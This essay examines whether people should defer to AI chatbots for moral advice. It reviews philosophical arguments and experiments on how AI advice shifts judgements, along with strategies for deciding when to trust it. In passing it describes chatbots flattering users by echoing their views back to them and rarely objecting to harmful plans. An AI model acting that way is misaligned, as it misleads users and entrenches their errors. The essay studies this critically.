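Hills doesn't object to asking for advice. Carol can ask the chatbot for its reasons and weigh them, because that exercises her understanding. Hills also accepts that people with poor moral judgement sometimes do better to follow someone else's. She therefore concludes that deference usually falls short of the ideal but isn't always wrong.

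### The case for deference

The best-known defence of deference is David Enoch's *A defense of moral deference* (2014). He argues, in the summary published as *Moral Deference*, that people must minimise their risk of doing wrong when all else is equal, so deferring to a moral expert is sometimes admirable and even required. Suppose Carol gets questions like this right 70% of the time and her adviser 90%. If she uses her own judgement for the sake of her moral understanding, she triples the risk of wronging her uncle, from 10% to 30%.

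Enoch also explains why deference feels wrong. Moral emotions respond to particular things, such as a broken promise or an uncle's disappointment, rather than to the bare fact that an action is wrong. From a verdict without reasons, Carol learns only that the action is wrong. On this account, deferring can be the right thing to do even though it doesn't move her emotionally.

His argument works only if the adviser is more reliable and Carol has grounds for thinking so. It also isn't much use in this case. Keeping her promise would cost her $100 and wrong nobody, so if she only wants to avoid doing wrong, she can sell to her uncle without consulting anyone. Deference is more useful when either choice might wrong someone, as in the daughter's decision about her father.

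The philosopher Karen Jones, whom Hills quotes, gives the defenders a better example. Peter is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at recognising it, except in blatant cases. Jones thinks he should believe women who tell him that certain men are sexist, even when he can't see why. She seems right, because Peter has evidence that his judgement is poor on this subject. Hills still seems right about Carol, who has no such evidence about promises, and the reason for keeping hers is easy to see.

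Paulina Sliwa, another defender, argues that the standard examples mislead. As Hills reports her view, some involve people who don't know basic moral truths, and their ignorance is troubling rather than their asking. Others involve disputed questions such as eating meat, where nobody should expect to find a reliable adviser. This second point gives the voter in question D a reason not to defer to a chatbot about assisted dying, even if deference is generally acceptable.

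*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) replies to Hills that something can be less than ideal without being bad. Carol gains no understanding by ignoring a reliable verdict. She could accept it and work out why it is right, although we don't yet know whether people who have an answer bother to do that.

### What is different about an AI adviser

A friend who tells Carol to keep her promise may not have time to explain why, but a chatbot will answer her objections and invent similar cases for as long as she likes. She can therefore get much more from it than pure moral testimony. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can provide moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than mainly deferential, and a long exchange with a chatbot might be cooperative in this sense.

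But a chatbot can argue just as fluently for the opposite verdict. For the experiments in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) had GPT-4o write a case for each side of the laptop dilemma. It praised the trust that comes from keeping a promise in one passage, and in the other it described the online sale as "a fair market opportunity" and wrote that the uncle would probably understand.

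The chatbot also has nothing to gain from the sale, unlike a cousin who wants the laptop himself. But its developer has an interest in pleasing Carol, and the chatbot loses nothing if her uncle stops trusting her. Landes and colleagues argue that deferring to a language model is especially inappropriate because its advice comes from statistical patterns in language, not any concern for truth, but a thermometer has no concern for truth either, and people reasonably trust it because they can check it. The more serious problem is that moral advice has no comparable check, whether it comes from a chatbot or a person.

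The number of people who use the same chatbot matters more. Suppose a thousand people face the same moral question and each asks a different friend. If the friends are independently right 80% of the time, about 800 people get the right answer. If all thousand people instead ask one chatbot that is right on 80% of questions, the expected number is the same, but they all get the same answer. If that answer is wrong, none of them has the right one and can point out the mistake.

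In *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, Fileva (2022) rejects the main explanations of what is wrong with deference, including Hills's, but still defends a moderate pessimism about it. According to Landes and colleagues, her alternative explanation is that people who defer contribute less to their moral community. This concern grows as more people defer to the same source. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2026) call for continuous monitoring and public reporting of how language models reason about morality, partly because the ethical theories that dominate their answers may shift over time.

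### Advisers that give verdicts and advisers that ask questions

Philosophers and engineers were proposing artificial moral advisers long before ChatGPT. The proposals that Landes and colleagues review differ in how much they leave to the user. Dietrich suggested in 2001 that machines could take over moral decisions completely. Savulescu and Maslen proposed a system to help reduce a user's biases. Lara and Deckers argued in 2020 for a "Socratic assistant" that would discuss moral questions with users and help them reach their own conclusions.

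A purely Socratic assistant would ask Carol questions rather than tell her what to do. It might ask what she said to her uncle, whether he has already turned down another laptop, and what she would think if he broke a similar promise to her. Carol would practice the abilities on Hills's list by answering, and she might use them again when the better job offer arrives.

Enoch's argument supports using an adviser that gives verdicts, provided it is reliable. If Carol's judgement is poor, questions may only help her find reasons for a bad decision. They would not help Peter much either, because he can't see what the women see. Questions can also steer people. "Would your uncle really mind?" and "Would you want him to keep his word to you?" lead towards different answers, and Carol may not notice the influence because nobody has recommended anything.

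A reasonable compromise is for the adviser to first ask Carol for her view and reasons, then raise what she has missed, and give a verdict only if she still wants one. But Landes and colleagues tested only advisers that made recommendations, so their experiments don't show whether people would learn more from questions.

### Three experiments with everyday dilemmas

Landes and colleagues wanted to know whether people change their minds because they find an AI's reasons convincing or because they defer to it. All the participants lived in the United Kingdom, and GPT-4o wrote all the advice. Participants used an unnumbered slider to mark what someone should do, and the researchers scored their answers from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

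In the first experiment, 189 people read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. Some saw only altruistic advice and others only selfish advice. Half the participants believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and the other half believed it came from "Frederick Shields", a fictional philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic, but his advice did not have significantly more effect.

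In the second experiment, 490 people gave their opinion on a dilemma and then tried out a system called AdviceAI. It gave useful replies to half of them. The researchers had instructed it to give the others useless replies, and it told someone with lazy teammates, for example, to try interpretive dance and buy potted plants. After three exchanges, everyone saw sensible-looking advice favoring one side of the original dilemma and answered again. Their answers changed by an average of 18.5 points, and the advice was not significantly less persuasive to people who had received useless replies.

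The third experiment tested the effect of the AI's reasons. All 663 participants used the good version of AdviceAI, which then recommended the selfish option. One group saw the recommendation with plausible reasons, another saw it with a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and a third saw it with absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200.

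The recommendation shifted people's judgements about as much when it came without reasons as when it came with good ones. When the reasons were absurd, judgements shifted 6.9 points in the opposite direction. The researchers had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it. The table compares people's ratings in the three experiments with the effect on their judgements.

| Comparison | Ratings | Difference in the effect of the advice |
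|---|---|---|
| Philosopher or ChatGPT | Reliability 57.6 and 51.1 out of 100 | About 2 points, not significant |
| Useful or useless earlier replies | Quality 38.0 and −33.4 on a scale from −50 to 50 | About 5 points more after useless replies, not significant |
| Good reasons or none | Higher with good reasons | About 3 points more with good reasons, not significant |
| No reasons or absurd ones | Higher with no reasons | About 14 points more with no reasons, significant |

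The standardised effect sizes show how much ratings and influence differed. In the second experiment, the two groups' ratings of AdviceAI's quality before the final advice differed by 3.44 standard deviations, a very large gap. In the first, the supposed author accounted for only about 4% of the otherwise unexplained variation in trustworthiness ratings (a partial eta squared of 0.04). In the third, the kind of reasons accounted for about 10% of the otherwise unexplained variation in how far people moved, mostly because of the absurd reasons.

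The margin of error in the first experiment was about 11 points either way, nearly as large as the effect of the advice, so that experiment alone cannot show that people and AI are equally persuasive. The second experiment gives better evidence. The advice had an effect of about 24 points after useful replies, and useless replies probably reduced that by no more than about 5 points. But the researchers had chosen two dilemmas in which the same advice had already proved persuasive, so the effect may be smaller in other dilemmas.

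Landes and colleagues conclude that people use a "seems good enough" rule of thumb, accepting a recommendation because the AI made it unless they notice something obviously wrong with that reply.

### Experiments with trolley problems

Earlier experiments used trolley problems, which ask whether to sacrifice one person to save five. For *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT about this choice in several equivalent wordings. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT influences users' judgment more than people think*. The researchers then showed each participant one of six replies, and the 767 people in the analysis tended to agree with the reply they read. It made little difference whether they thought ChatGPT or a human moral adviser had written it.

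If ChatGPT's verdict depends on incidental wording and users follow it, then that wording partly determines what they believe about killing. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, but newer models still changed some moral recommendations when Tennant and colleagues reversed the order of the arguments.

A larger experiment tested whether the arguments mattered. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that people followed advice about a trolley problem whether or not it included an argument. The published version, *Justification optional*, reports a sample of 1,269 and the same result when participants thought the advice came from a human. It suggests that any advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, the problem is not limited to chatbots, though they make such advice much easier to get.

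This agrees with the third experiment by Landes and colleagues, which used a different kind of dilemma and kept the advice about the same length with and without reasons. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) also found no meaningful difference between the influence of AI and human advice in four further studies of both sacrificial and everyday dilemmas. Together these results make it much more likely that AI and human advice are similarly persuasive.

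Wolff's results also show that people are selective about the advice they follow. In the first study, advice to respect moral rules changed people's choices, while advice to maximise the number of lives saved had little effect. When a human and an AI disagreed, participants chose which advice to follow based on its content and how helpful it seemed, not on who gave it.

### Distrusting an adviser and following it anyway

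People say they distrust AI on moral questions. University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises four experiments by Myers and Everett with 2,604 participants. The participants trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, even when both gave the same advice. They trusted both kinds of adviser less when the advice was to harm a few people to benefit many, and they expected AI to give such advice more often. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with the AI more in future than with a human.

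That last result helps explain how people can distrust AI and still be influenced by it. When people rate their trust in AI, they give an opinion of AI in general, but Carol is reading one reply and may find it sensible. In Wolff's studies, people's ratings of the advice's helpfulness predicted whether they changed their decision.

A small gap in trust should also produce only a small gap in influence. Suppose Carol is undecided and thinks a philosopher would be right 70% of the time and a chatbot 65% of the time. The philosopher's verdict should make her 70% confident in it and the chatbot's 65%, a difference that an experiment with a margin of error of 11 points would miss. This could explain the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, but not the second, in which participants had seen AdviceAI fail badly. They may have judged its last reply on its own merits, since their average rating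 of AdviceAI's quality rose from −33.4 to 0.6 after they read that reply.

People may also fail to notice that they have been influenced. In the 2023 experiment, 80% of participants said the advice had not affected their answers, but only 67% thought the same of other people. Some of the 80% would have given the same answer anyway, but the overall shift in answers shows that others were wrong.

An AI's influence on people's moral judgements may depend more on how unsure they are than on how much they trust AI. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) had 130 younger and older adults judge two trolley problems and then read ChatGPT's argument against their own answer. About 32% reversed their judgement on one problem and 37% on the other. General trust in AI did not predict who reversed, but low confidence in the first answer did.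 Everyone saw a counterargument, so the study doesn't show how many would have changed their minds if asked again without one.

Distrust may have more effect on whether people ask a chatbot for moral advice than on whether they follow it. All these experiments gave people advice whether or not they wanted it, but someone who distrusts chatbots may never ask for it.

### Whether the participants were really deferring

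A bare recommendation may work as well as a reasoned one because participants can think of the reason themselves. Anyone can see why someone might prefer $300 to $200, so participants who saw only the recommendation to sell online may have thought of that reason and changed their minds because of it. The finding therefore does not prove that people follow AI without understanding, as Hills worries they do. The experiment would test deference better if the decisive reason were one that participants were unlikely to think of.

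The shifts were also partial. Across the groups that saw good reasons or none, the average answer moved from 25.3 to 16.9, which is still on the altruistic side. Hills is concerned with judgements that rest entirely on someone else's, but most of these participants seem to have treated the AI's opinion as one consideration among several. Landes and colleagues count this as deference because their broader definition requires only giving someone's word considerable weight.

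Enoch's defence doesn't clearly cover these participants either. It justifies deferring to an adviser who is more reliable than oneself, but people who had watched AdviceAI talk nonsense were moved about as much as people who had seen it do well. If they were deferring, they were ignoring evidence about its reliability. They may instead have judged the final advice on its merits, in which case they had less need of the earlier evidence but were not simply deferring.

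None of this shows that AI advice weakens moral understanding over time. Landes and colleagues measured opinions about fictional people minutes after the advice, and they suspect that the effects may fade quickly. They also did not test the abilities that Hills describes. Researchers could test these by giving people advice about the laptop, with or without reasons, and a week later asking them, without advice, about someone who has accepted a job and then received a better offer. If the people who had read the reasons handled the new case better, they would have learned something that the slider did not measure.

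## Which trust strategies remain usable

Someone who cannot test a moral answer may hope to find a good moral adviser instead. The philosopher Michael Cholbi considers this hopeless. Cholbi (2007), in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem*, argues that even if moral experts exist, the people who need them cannot identify them. Put in terms of cognitive islands, his argument goes roughly as follows:

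1. Morality is a cognitive island, so it takes moral expertise to recognise a moral expert.
2. People without moral expertise therefore cannot identify a moral expert.
3. People with moral expertise do not need one.
4. So nobody can use a moral expert's advice.

Premise 1 applies to an expert's reasons as well as her verdicts, because telling good moral reasons from bad ones takes moral discernment. Nguyen adds that the argument works only if morality also has no link to a field that novices can test.

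Nguyen accepts premise 2 for complete novices, but hardly anyone is a complete novice about right and wrong. If macroeconomics is an island too, the premise may weaken C more than it weakens D, because many voters know that they know nothing about macroeconomics.

He rejects premise 3. If it were true of every island, trained musicians would never ask each other which albums to buy. Most people who want moral advice know something about morality, and they can use what they know to find someone who knows more.

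### What a partial expert can do

In one of Nguyen's cases, a teacher takes a month to reach moral conclusions that his friend reaches in moments. When he has to decide at once whether to report a student for plagiarism, he can reasonably follow her judgement. In another case, a man knows he misjudges what is racially offensive. He trusts a friend about a Halloween costume because the friend has good judgement on the moral questions the man can assess himself.

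Both cases depend on the friend having reached their views independently. A chatbot that has seen the user's opinion may only be repeating it. To find out whether a chatbot shares her moral judgement, the daughter in A should describe some past dilemmas without revealing what she thought, then compare its answers with her own.

Nguyen's reply defends private trust but not public certification, since he agrees with McGrath that no test of moral expertise could settle disputes between people with different moral views. So no company or regulator could certify a chatbot's verdicts on D to everyone's satisfaction. Even *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics*, which argues that hospital ethicists can be experts who give substantive moral advice, says a central obstacle is that they lack suitable feedback on their performance.

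### How an echo chamber runs away

People who use their own moral judgement to choose advisers will choose bad ones if that judgement is bad. Suppose the daughter's brother gives slightly too much weight to his own convenience.

1. He asks three people how much he owes his father. By his standards, the most sensible is the one who tells him to put himself first.
2. He adopts her reasons and now gives his convenience more weight than before.
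3. The next time he needs advice, someone he would once have found callous seems reasonable, and someone balanced seems preachy.
4. His new advisers agree with each other, so he becomes more confident.

Nguyen calls this a runaway personal echo chamber. It threatens people who rely on others to check their judgement, choose those others by the same judgement, and have no independent way to discover that both are failing. The brother need not be lazy or dishonest to end up in one. He can hear everyone but trusts the wrong people, so his situation differs from the two that Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* describes. An epistemic bubble leaves out relevant voices, perhaps by accident, and a social echo chamber actively excludes and discredits them.

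How bad must a person's judgement be before it misleads her about whom to trust? Suppose she rates two advisers by how often they agree with her on yes-or-no questions, and her mistakes are unrelated to theirs. One adviser is right 90% of the time and the other 30%.

| How often she is right | Agreement with the good adviser | Agreement with the bad adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 38% |
| 60% | 58% | 46% |
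| 40% | 42% | 54% |

She prefers the good adviser as long as she is right more than half the time. This fits Nguyen's examples, which mostly involve people with deeply flawed standards, such as a Ku Klux Klan member. But a small flaw can cause trouble if the mistakes are concentrated in one area. The brother may judge most matters well but be wrong more often than right about his own duties, and he will choose badly in that area.

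Facts can interrupt the process in A. If his advisers assured him that their father manages well alone, and a neighbour then finds the father on the floor, he has a reason to doubt them that doesn't depend on his moral standards. There are fewer such surprises in D once people agree on how the law works in practice.

### When the adviser adapts to the user

Nguyen suggests that technology could speed up the process by letting people search through more advisers. A chatbot that adapts to its user makes the search unnecessary. If it gives the woman in the table her own answer back 95% of the time, it agrees with her more often than the good adviser does in every row. When she is right 60% of the time, the chatbot is right 59% of the time, yet she prefers it to an adviser who is right 90% of the time. So a flattering chatbot can trap even people with fairly good judgement if they judge advisers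 by agreement. Repeating their standards back to them doesn't in itself make those standards worse, but it can make them more certain and less inclined to ask anyone else.

An AI that disagrees might interrupt the process. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, discussed them with GPT-4o, and judged again. In 448 of the sessions, GPT-4o argued for one side, which was correct about half the time. The table shows how many participants ended with the right answer.

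| | Participant began right | Participant began wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI argued for the right answer | 90% | 75% |
| AI argued for the wrong answer | 49% | 19% |

Few people corrected a mistake when the AI supported it, but three-quarters did when the AI contradicted it. However, the AI also persuaded about half of the people who started with the right answer to abandon it. Disagreement from the AI therefore helps only if the AI is right often enough, and nobody can measure how often it is right on moral questions.

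*Just the Facts* (2026) examines how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. One of its experiments compared a three-round conversation with GPT-5.2, a single message tailored to the participant's reasons, and a conversation about an unrelated topic. Conspiracy theories are a more favourable case than questions such as what a son owes his father, because they are claims about what happened, and an AI can answer them with evidence that outsiders can check.

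Nguyen also considers the more radical strategy of listening to everyone instead of choosing advisers. In computer models by Baumgaertner that he describes, this works only if more confident people are also more often right. Otherwise it spreads whichever beliefs are most entrenched. A chatbot trained on many people's writing is a little like someone who listens to everyone, and its confident tone doesn't reliably show whether it is right.

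### Scores and contradictions

A user can trust a system on her own question because it has scored well on other subjects. This assumes that the same ability produces both kinds of answers. The assumption is reasonable for the friend with good moral judgement, whose sensitivity to other people probably extends to other topics. It is riskier for a chatbot, which may do well on familiar dilemmas because it has read about them. Looking up a score takes little time, but the user has to find one for the version she is using. The strategy fails for the translator forecast, because good scores on next month's events are weak evidence of accuracy about 2040. For the verdict in D, there is no score that both sides would accept.

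Users can look for inconsistency between two answers to any of the four questions. This takes a few minutes and assumes only that nothing relevant changed between the answers. It can expose a chatbot that takes the side of whichever sibling is typing, but not one that tells everyone to put themselves first. The check can therefore help users reject answers, but not confirm them.

### Reasons without the verdict

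If the daughter uses the chatbot's reasons and ignores its recommendation, she needs to be able to judge those reasons, but she doesn't need to know how reliable its recommendations are.

This strategy also answers a second worry Nguyen discusses, that people who rate advisers by agreement could seemingly never discover that someone has better judgement than they do. He replies with the case of a student who keeps finding, on reflection, that his academic adviser's arguments are better than his own. The student judges the arguments himself, but he has evidence that the adviser knows more because the better ones keep coming from the adviser.

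A chatbot can also keep producing good arguments, but it will do so for either side on request. The daughter can therefore start a new conversation and ask for a case against whatever has just persuaded her. If the second case persuades her as easily as the first, she has learned that she is undecided, and she shouldn't take the chatbot's persuasiveness as a sign of good judgment.

Because a bare recommendation can influence people about as much as one with good reasons, she should ask from the start for considerations without a verdict. Weighing them takes time and effort, and she may not notice what is missing. The strategy works worst for C, where the reasons are mostly studies whose methods a layperson cannot assess.

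### The strongest case against one's own view

Organisations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to challenge the prevailing opinion. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people struggle to argue for what they don't believe, so their objections can be superficial. Maintaining the role can also strain relationships. An AI avoids both problems, and the paper cites an experiment in which an AI devil's advocate improved group decisions under the right conditions.

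Two experiments tested whether hearing both sides improves judgement. In the other 448 sessions that Rahman and colleagues ran, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a similar setup in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with Claude Opus 4.5 and claims about ten unfamiliar technologies. For example, participants had to decide whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research.

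| Claims | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Two opposed AIs | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | One AI | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Unfamiliar technologies | Two opposed AIs | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Unfamiliar technologies | One AI | 51.3% | 48.8% |

People improved when they heard both sides, but not when they heard a single adviser. In the COVID-19 experiment, hearing both sides also made their confidence more realistic, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335, which is worse than the score for always saying 50%. The large gain in the second experiment is less convincing because participants in the debate group began below the 50% they would have got by guessing, so some of the improvement may be a return to chance.

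The single adviser was also unusually bad, since it argued for the wrong answer about half the time. In the COVID-19 sessions, people ended up right 84% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 37% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. If they had responded in the same way to a better adviser, one that was right more than about 70% of the time would have led them to the right answer more often than the debate did. Hearing both sides is therefore most useful when the user has no idea whether the chatbot is that reliable, which is the case for much of A to D.

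In both experiments, the same model argued both sides, so someone with only one chatbot can copy the method. Carro and colleagues did not tell the debaters what the participants believed, and a user should hide her view too. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants could ask an assistant to argue for either of two answers, and were warned that at least one argument had to be faulty and that both could be. Likewise, if the daughter finds a mistake in the case for leaving her job, that does not prove she should stay.

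These findings apply most directly to factual claims like those in C. On moral questions, there is evidence that opposing arguments change people's minds, but not that they lead to better judgments. In the trolley experiment by Tamura and colleagues, about a third of participants reversed their answers. When the problem involved pushing a man off a footbridge, older people with lower scores on cognitive tests were more likely to move towards the AI's view. This could mean that some gave in because the argument was hard to answer. The voter should use the opposing case on D to find considerations she had missed, and wait a day before deciding whether it has changed her mind.

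### A person who can object

A friend may know things about the daughter that she never typed, and may bring them up without being asked. Nguyen argues that people have particular trouble seeing their own moral mistakes, and that good friends can help even when they say nothing. If they would normally object to bad behaviour, their silence is some evidence that nothing is wrong.

A chatbot's silence is much weaker evidence that a plan is good than a friend's silence. Suppose a friend would object to 60% of bad plans and 5% of good ones. If the daughter thinks her plan is equally likely to be good or bad, the friend's silence lowers the probability that it is bad from 50% to 30%. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested openly objected to only about 12% of harmful or irresponsible actions. If a chatbot objects to 12% of bad plans and 5% of good ones, its silence lowers the probability only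 to 48%.

This strategy assumes that the other person knows something relevant and will speak honestly. The daughter must give up some privacy, and she may start a quarrel if the obvious person to ask is her brother. A friend can also share the chatbot's weaknesses. In another of Nguyen's cases, someone hurt by a spouse's remark describes it to a friend, who agrees that it was malicious after hearing only one side. The strategy fails completely for someone deep in a runaway echo chamber, who has chosen all their friends by the same bad test. The daughter can reduce this risk by asking someone she did not choose for their opinions, such as a relative, a colleague or her father's nurse.

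If she asks several people, she should collect their opinions separately. Carro and colleagues had small groups discuss the claims after reading the debate, and individual accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it. In a separate analysis that combined individual answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it.

### Systems that decline to answer

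When a system says it cannot answer some questions, its other answers deserve more trust only if it declines the questions it is more likely to get wrong. Suppose a system answers 60% of questions correctly overall, but only 30% of the hardest two-fifths. If it declines the hardest two-fifths, it answers 80% of the rest correctly. If it declines the same number at random, its accuracy on the rest stays at about 60%.

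Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond when an AI sometimes gives no advice. The analysis covered 455 people who each made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and two or three bad ones. Participants chose an option, read the AI's response and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would give advice when its input was likely to help, and on two decisions it displayed "No advice available."

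Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. The table shows how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Felt expert in finance (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Did not (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed statistically significantly between people who felt expert and people who didn't, although the fall among those who didn't was not significant by itself. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention.

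Among people who considered themselves experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted advice on questions they had first answered wrongly. Acceptance fell from 56.7% early on to 41.4% later among those who always received advice, but rose from 60.6% before the first abstention to 67.2% afterwards among those whose AI sometimes abstained. This comparison is based on only 182 answers.

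Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to reduced mental effort. People who felt they were experts reported less effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.14 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). But the estimated effect of reduced effort on acceptance was only 2.3 percentage points, which leaves most of the 15-point difference unexplained. The researchers also measured effort after people had made their decisions.

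The AI abstained at random, so its silences contained no information about the quality of its other advice. Yet people who felt expert accepted more of that advice than people whose AI always answered. The advice was always sound, and an exploratory analysis suggests that they made better decisions as a result. Accepting more advice from a worse adviser could have hurt them. Like most people who ask A to D, the participants did not learn during the experiment whether the advice was right.

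Before giving a chatbot credit for admitting its limits, the daughter can ask it one question it could not know the answer to, such as why her brother didn't ring last week, and one it could, such as what the notice terms are in a contract she pastes in. A good system will decline the first and answer the second. If it attaches the same disclaimer to both, she learns nothing from the disclaimer. If she prefers a cautious system, it may withhold useful answers.

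### Reversible steps

The daughter can also reduce how much depends on the answer. Suppose she thinks her father is equally likely to need care for months or for years. She scores each result from 0 to 10. Taking three months of unpaid leave would lower her score by one point, but she expects to know more by the end of it.

| Choice | Care for months | Care for years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
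| Resign now | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Stay at work | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Take leave, then choose correctly | 9 | 7 | 8 |

If a chatbot tells her to resign and her father needs care for years, she loses eight points by following the advice. If it tells her to stay and he has only months to live, she loses six. If she takes leave first, she loses one point in either case, so the chatbot's recommendation matters much less.

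The last row assumes that she will know the right choice after three months. If she chooses correctly only with probability q, the average is 7q + 1, which exceeds the 6 points for staying only if q is above about 71%. If she learns nothing from the leave and chooses at random afterwards, the average is 4.5, worse than resigning immediately. A reversible step is therefore worth taking mainly for what she can learn from it, so she should plan it like an experiment.

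- Before asking for leave, she finds out whether she would return to the same job, what happens to her pension and insurance, and whether her employer will put this in writing. If the employer refuses to guarantee her return, the leave may be a resignation under another name.
- She tests both options. If she spends three months doing all the care herself, she will learn what leaving is like but nothing about paid care. A carer could come two days a week, so that she and her father find out whether that works.
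- She writes down in advance what would decide the matter. For example, she might resign if the doctors expect her father to live for less than a year, and return if he accepts the carer and the family can pay for one.
- She sets a date for the decision and tells her brother that the arrangement ends then. Otherwise he may come to regard the care as her job, and a temporary arrangement will become permanent without anyone having chosen it.

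A chatbot can list questions for the doctor, draft the letter to her employer and point out costs she forgot, and she can check most of this work. When the leave ends, she can give it the new facts and ask for the strongest argument for each option.

Ruth and Helen should each avoid the step that she could not undo. Staying at work leaves the option of resigning later, but it can also cause permanent losses. Ruth, the nurse whose father has about six months to live, could fairly easily find another job if she resigned, but she could not get back the months with him. If her employer takes six weeks to consider a request for leave, she loses about a quarter of the time she wanted to spend with him. For Helen, resigning is harder to reverse than staying because her field rarely rehires people.

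The student who asks B can choose a degree that combines languages with another subject, or a course that lets her switch after a year. She may not learn languages as well as a specialist would, but her plans no longer depend on one forecast. For C, a legislature can raise the minimum wage in small steps and stop if jobs disappear, though an individual voter can't arrange this. D leaves even less room to correct a mistake. Parliament can repeal a law on assisted dying, but it cannot bring back anyone who died under it, and lifting a ban later does not help people who suffered under it.

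### Withholding trust

Ignoring the answer protects the user from bad advice but also deprives her of good advice, and she may still have to decide. If the daughter disregards the chatbot, she has to rely on her own judgement or other people's, which she can't fully check either. Withholding trust is therefore a poor strategy if it means relying without question on what she already believed.

Withholding judgment works better for part of an answer than for all of it. The student can ignore a precise figure for 2040 and still use the chatbot's account of what translators do today. A voter can read the arguments on assisted dying without adopting the chatbot's verdict. She can also remain undecided on C, unless she has to vote on a particular rise. The strategy fails when delay is itself a choice, as it is for Ruth.

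### The strategies and the four questions

In this table, a strategy is "usable" if it can reasonably change what someone believes or does, even if it can't establish that an answer is right.

| Strategy | A: leave my job? | B: translators in 2040? | C: minimum wage and jobs? | D: assisted dying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry trust over from scored subjects | Weak: tests omit her family | Weak: scores cover short periods | Weak: exam scores don't test job estimates | Useless: no agreed score |
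| Look for inconsistency | Usable: exposes side-taking | Usable: exposes impossible probabilities | Usable: exposes answers that follow wording | Usable: exposes reversible verdicts |
| Take the reasons, leave the verdict | Usable: she can judge most of them | Weak: they require market knowledge | Weak: she can't assess the studies | Usable: moral reasons are open to her |
| Ask for the range and the opposing case | Usable: reveals missed options | Weak: many scenarios, no sound weights | Usable: helped people judge factual claims | Usable: for understanding, not a verdict |
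| Ask a person who disagrees or knows her | Usable: they know what she omitted | Weak: they can't see 2040 either | Weak: unless they know the research | Usable: opponents can correct their side |
| Prefer a system that admits its limits | Weak: silences may be arbitrary | Weak: only short-term silences are testable | Weak: she can't tell if silences fit | Weak: silence doesn't validate other verdicts |
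| Choose reversible steps | Usable: leave first, if time allows | Usable: a degree with alternatives | Weak: legislatures can, voters can't | Useless: deaths are irreversible |
| Withhold trust | Weak: she still has to decide | Usable: for the 2040 figure | Usable: she can stay undecided | Usable: for the moral verdict |
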